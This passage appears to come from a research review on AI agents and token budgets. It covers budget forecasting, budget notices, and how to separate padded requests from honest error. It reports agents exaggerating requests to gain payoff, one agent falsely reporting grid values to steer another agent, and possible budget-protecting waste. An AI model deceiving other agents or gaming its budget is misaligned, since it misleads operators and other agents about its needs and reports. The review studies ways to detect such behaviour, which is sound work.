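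The agents in these bidding games and in the simulated warehouse had instructions to maximise their own payoff. Huang and colleagues' server prompts always included the agent's own task quality as a goal, and Zhou and colleagues' prompts included the value of being selected. The experiments therefore test how well agents pursue an assigned payoff. An agent with an ordinary job and no stated payoff might not exaggerate at all.

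### Whether agents know what they need

A request is padded if it exceeds what the agent expects to need, so it matters how well agents can predict their needs. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. The researchers recorded each run without a budget limit, then replayed it to the model. At each step, they asked the model to estimate a range for the resources it would still need, or to say that it could not finish. The forecasts had no effect on the budget, so the models had nothing to gain by exaggerating.

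In all four settings, all five models underestimated their remaining costs more often than they overestimated them. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result, in the warehouse, where the true cost fell within its predicted range 50.2% of the time. Qwen3-235B never gave a correct range on the search questions. Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at judging whether they would finish.

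The models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Lin and colleagues found that stopping a run once the model declared it impossible would save 28–64% of the tokens spent on failed runs. This would lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

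Models also have trouble dividing a budget among several tasks. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, with a single budget to share among them. The budget was either 20% or 80% of what the model normally used on such a set. The researchers also tested each model on every problem separately, with budgets of different sizes, to calculate how the model could best have divided the shared budget.

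The calculated division would have scored higher than the model did in 71 of the 72 combinations of model, subject, budget and access to tools. When the budget was tight, the models most often missed a solvable problem because they had used too much of the budget on others. When it was looser, they more often stopped work on a problem too soon. Some of the gap was unavoidable, because the calculation used test results that weren't available to the model in advance. But with the looser budget and no tools, three of six models would have scored higher by giving each problem an equal share of the budget.

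An agent can also leave tokens unused because it misunderstands the task. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents budgets of 5 million tokens, and many ran out. One agent stopped with almost 4.95 million left because it thought it had 49 items to process when there were millions. Someone who looked only at its token use might have concluded that its budget was far too large.

Poor forecasting should make budget protection less likely. A department gains little by protecting money it rarely needs. Similarly, an agent that underestimated how often it would need a large budget would have less reason to waste tokens to keep it, and would then give up budget it later needed.

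### Telling an agent about its budget

An agent can respond to a budget rule only if it pays attention to its budget. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, using 5,835 runs in which agents repaired short programs. The researchers varied whether they enforced a budget and whether they told the agent about it. Some agents instead saw an unrelated sentence of similar length, as a placebo. The table gives the main results for 136 repair tasks with a budget of 1,532 tokens. Each row covers 544 runs.

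| What the agent faced | Tasks solved | Average tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| No budget | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| A stated budget that nobody enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| An enforced budget that nobody mentioned | 53.5% | 630 |
| An enforced budget and an unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 602 |
| An enforced budget that the prompt stated | 57.9% | 609 |

Enforcing the budget lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points, and telling agents about the budget didn't help. Their success rate was 2.8 points lower than that of agents shown an unrelated sentence as a placebo (95% confidence interval from 6.2 points lower to 0.7 points higher). Informed agents did 4.4 points better than agents that saw no extra sentence, so without the placebo the researchers might have concluded that the information helped. Changing the wording or reminding agents how many tokens they had left also made little difference.

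In tests by Nabi and colleagues, agents that were told of a budget that was not enforced used about six times the stated amount on average. Much of this came from the 22% of runs that continued until they hit a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens. If a budget has so little effect on how an agent does its current task, the agent seems unlikely to waste tokens to protect its next budget. But the main model, Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion parameters, is small by current standards, and it had no later budget to protect.

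A budget warning can help an agent that might otherwise run out of tokens before producing anything. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) reports that one model, limited to 115,000 output tokens per test, passed only 1 of 48 tests that required it to build a simulation. In 26 of them, it submitted the empty template because it ran out of tokens before writing anything. A notice about its budget helped the agent stop in time. Nabi and colleagues' agents submitted a complete program on every turn, so they had less to lose by running out, which may explain why the information didn't help them.

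### Separating padding from honest error

An agent can request more than it needs without deliberately padding the request. Some software uses a fixed formula to reserve tokens for each call to a model. *Token Budgets* (2026) found that, over 5,190 calls, one such formula reserved a mean of 6.2 times and a median of 2.5 times the tokens actually used. The slack came from the formula's wide safety margin.

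Padding can also go unnoticed when an agent underestimates its needs, as the models in BAGEN usually did. Suppose three agents each need 1,000 tokens. In the table, the forecast is what each agent would estimate if it had nothing to gain, and the request is what it asks for when it would benefit from spare tokens.

| Agent | Forecast | Request | Padding | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, overestimates | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 | 500 |
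| Honest, underestimates | 700 | 700 | 0 | −300 |
| Pads, underestimates | 700 | 1,000 | 300 | 0 |

An operator who compared requests only with actual use would suspect the first agent and trust the third. To measure padding, the operator has to compare each request with the forecast the same agent gives when it has nothing to gain. Zhou and colleagues made this kind of comparison using neutral reports.

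If an agent's task fails when its tokens run out, the agent may sensibly request more than it expects to use. A forecast that carries no such risk would be lower, and the difference would look like padding even if the agent was only being cautious. Researchers who compare requests with forecasts should therefore give running out the same consequences in both cases and change only whether the agent benefits from spare tokens.

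The pattern of errors can also reveal a motive. In another example from Huang and colleagues, one agent knew the values of positions on a grid and reported them to a second agent. Eight of its 16 reports were false. It reported all four positions worth 1 as worth 2, and all four positions worth 2 as worth less, but was accurate about every position worth 0 or −1. Random mistakes would be unlikely to produce this pattern, which steered the other agent away from the best positions. Huang and colleagues presented this case to illustrate deception, so the 50% rate isn't an estimate of how often agents lie.

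Operators could also check an agent's request against an independent forecast. *TokenCast* (2026) describes a system that predicts, while an agent is working, how many tokens the agent will use. But if the system learned from runs in which agents had wasted tokens to protect their budgets, its estimate of what a task needs would include that waste.

Researchers could test for the ratchet effect by giving an agent a series of tasks and changing only how the next budget is set. In one version the budget would be fixed, and in the other it would rise or fall with the number of tokens the agent had used. Both prompts should be about the same length, since Nabi and colleagues found that even an irrelevant sentence can change the results. If the agent used more tokens under the second rule without producing better work, and stopped doing so on the last task, it would probably be protecting its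 budget. An agent that merely misjudged its needs would have no reason to follow that pattern.

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) uses a similar comparison to test whether models plan ahead. Sixteen models ran simulated businesses for one quarter, and the researchers compared how much each model increased its protection against shortages when the business could lose customers and when conditions were normal. Researchers could adapt this design by making the next quarter's budget depend on the model's spending in the current one. They should also let the model explain a low-spending quarter to whoever sets the budget, since an agent that can ask for an exception may not need to spend wastefully.
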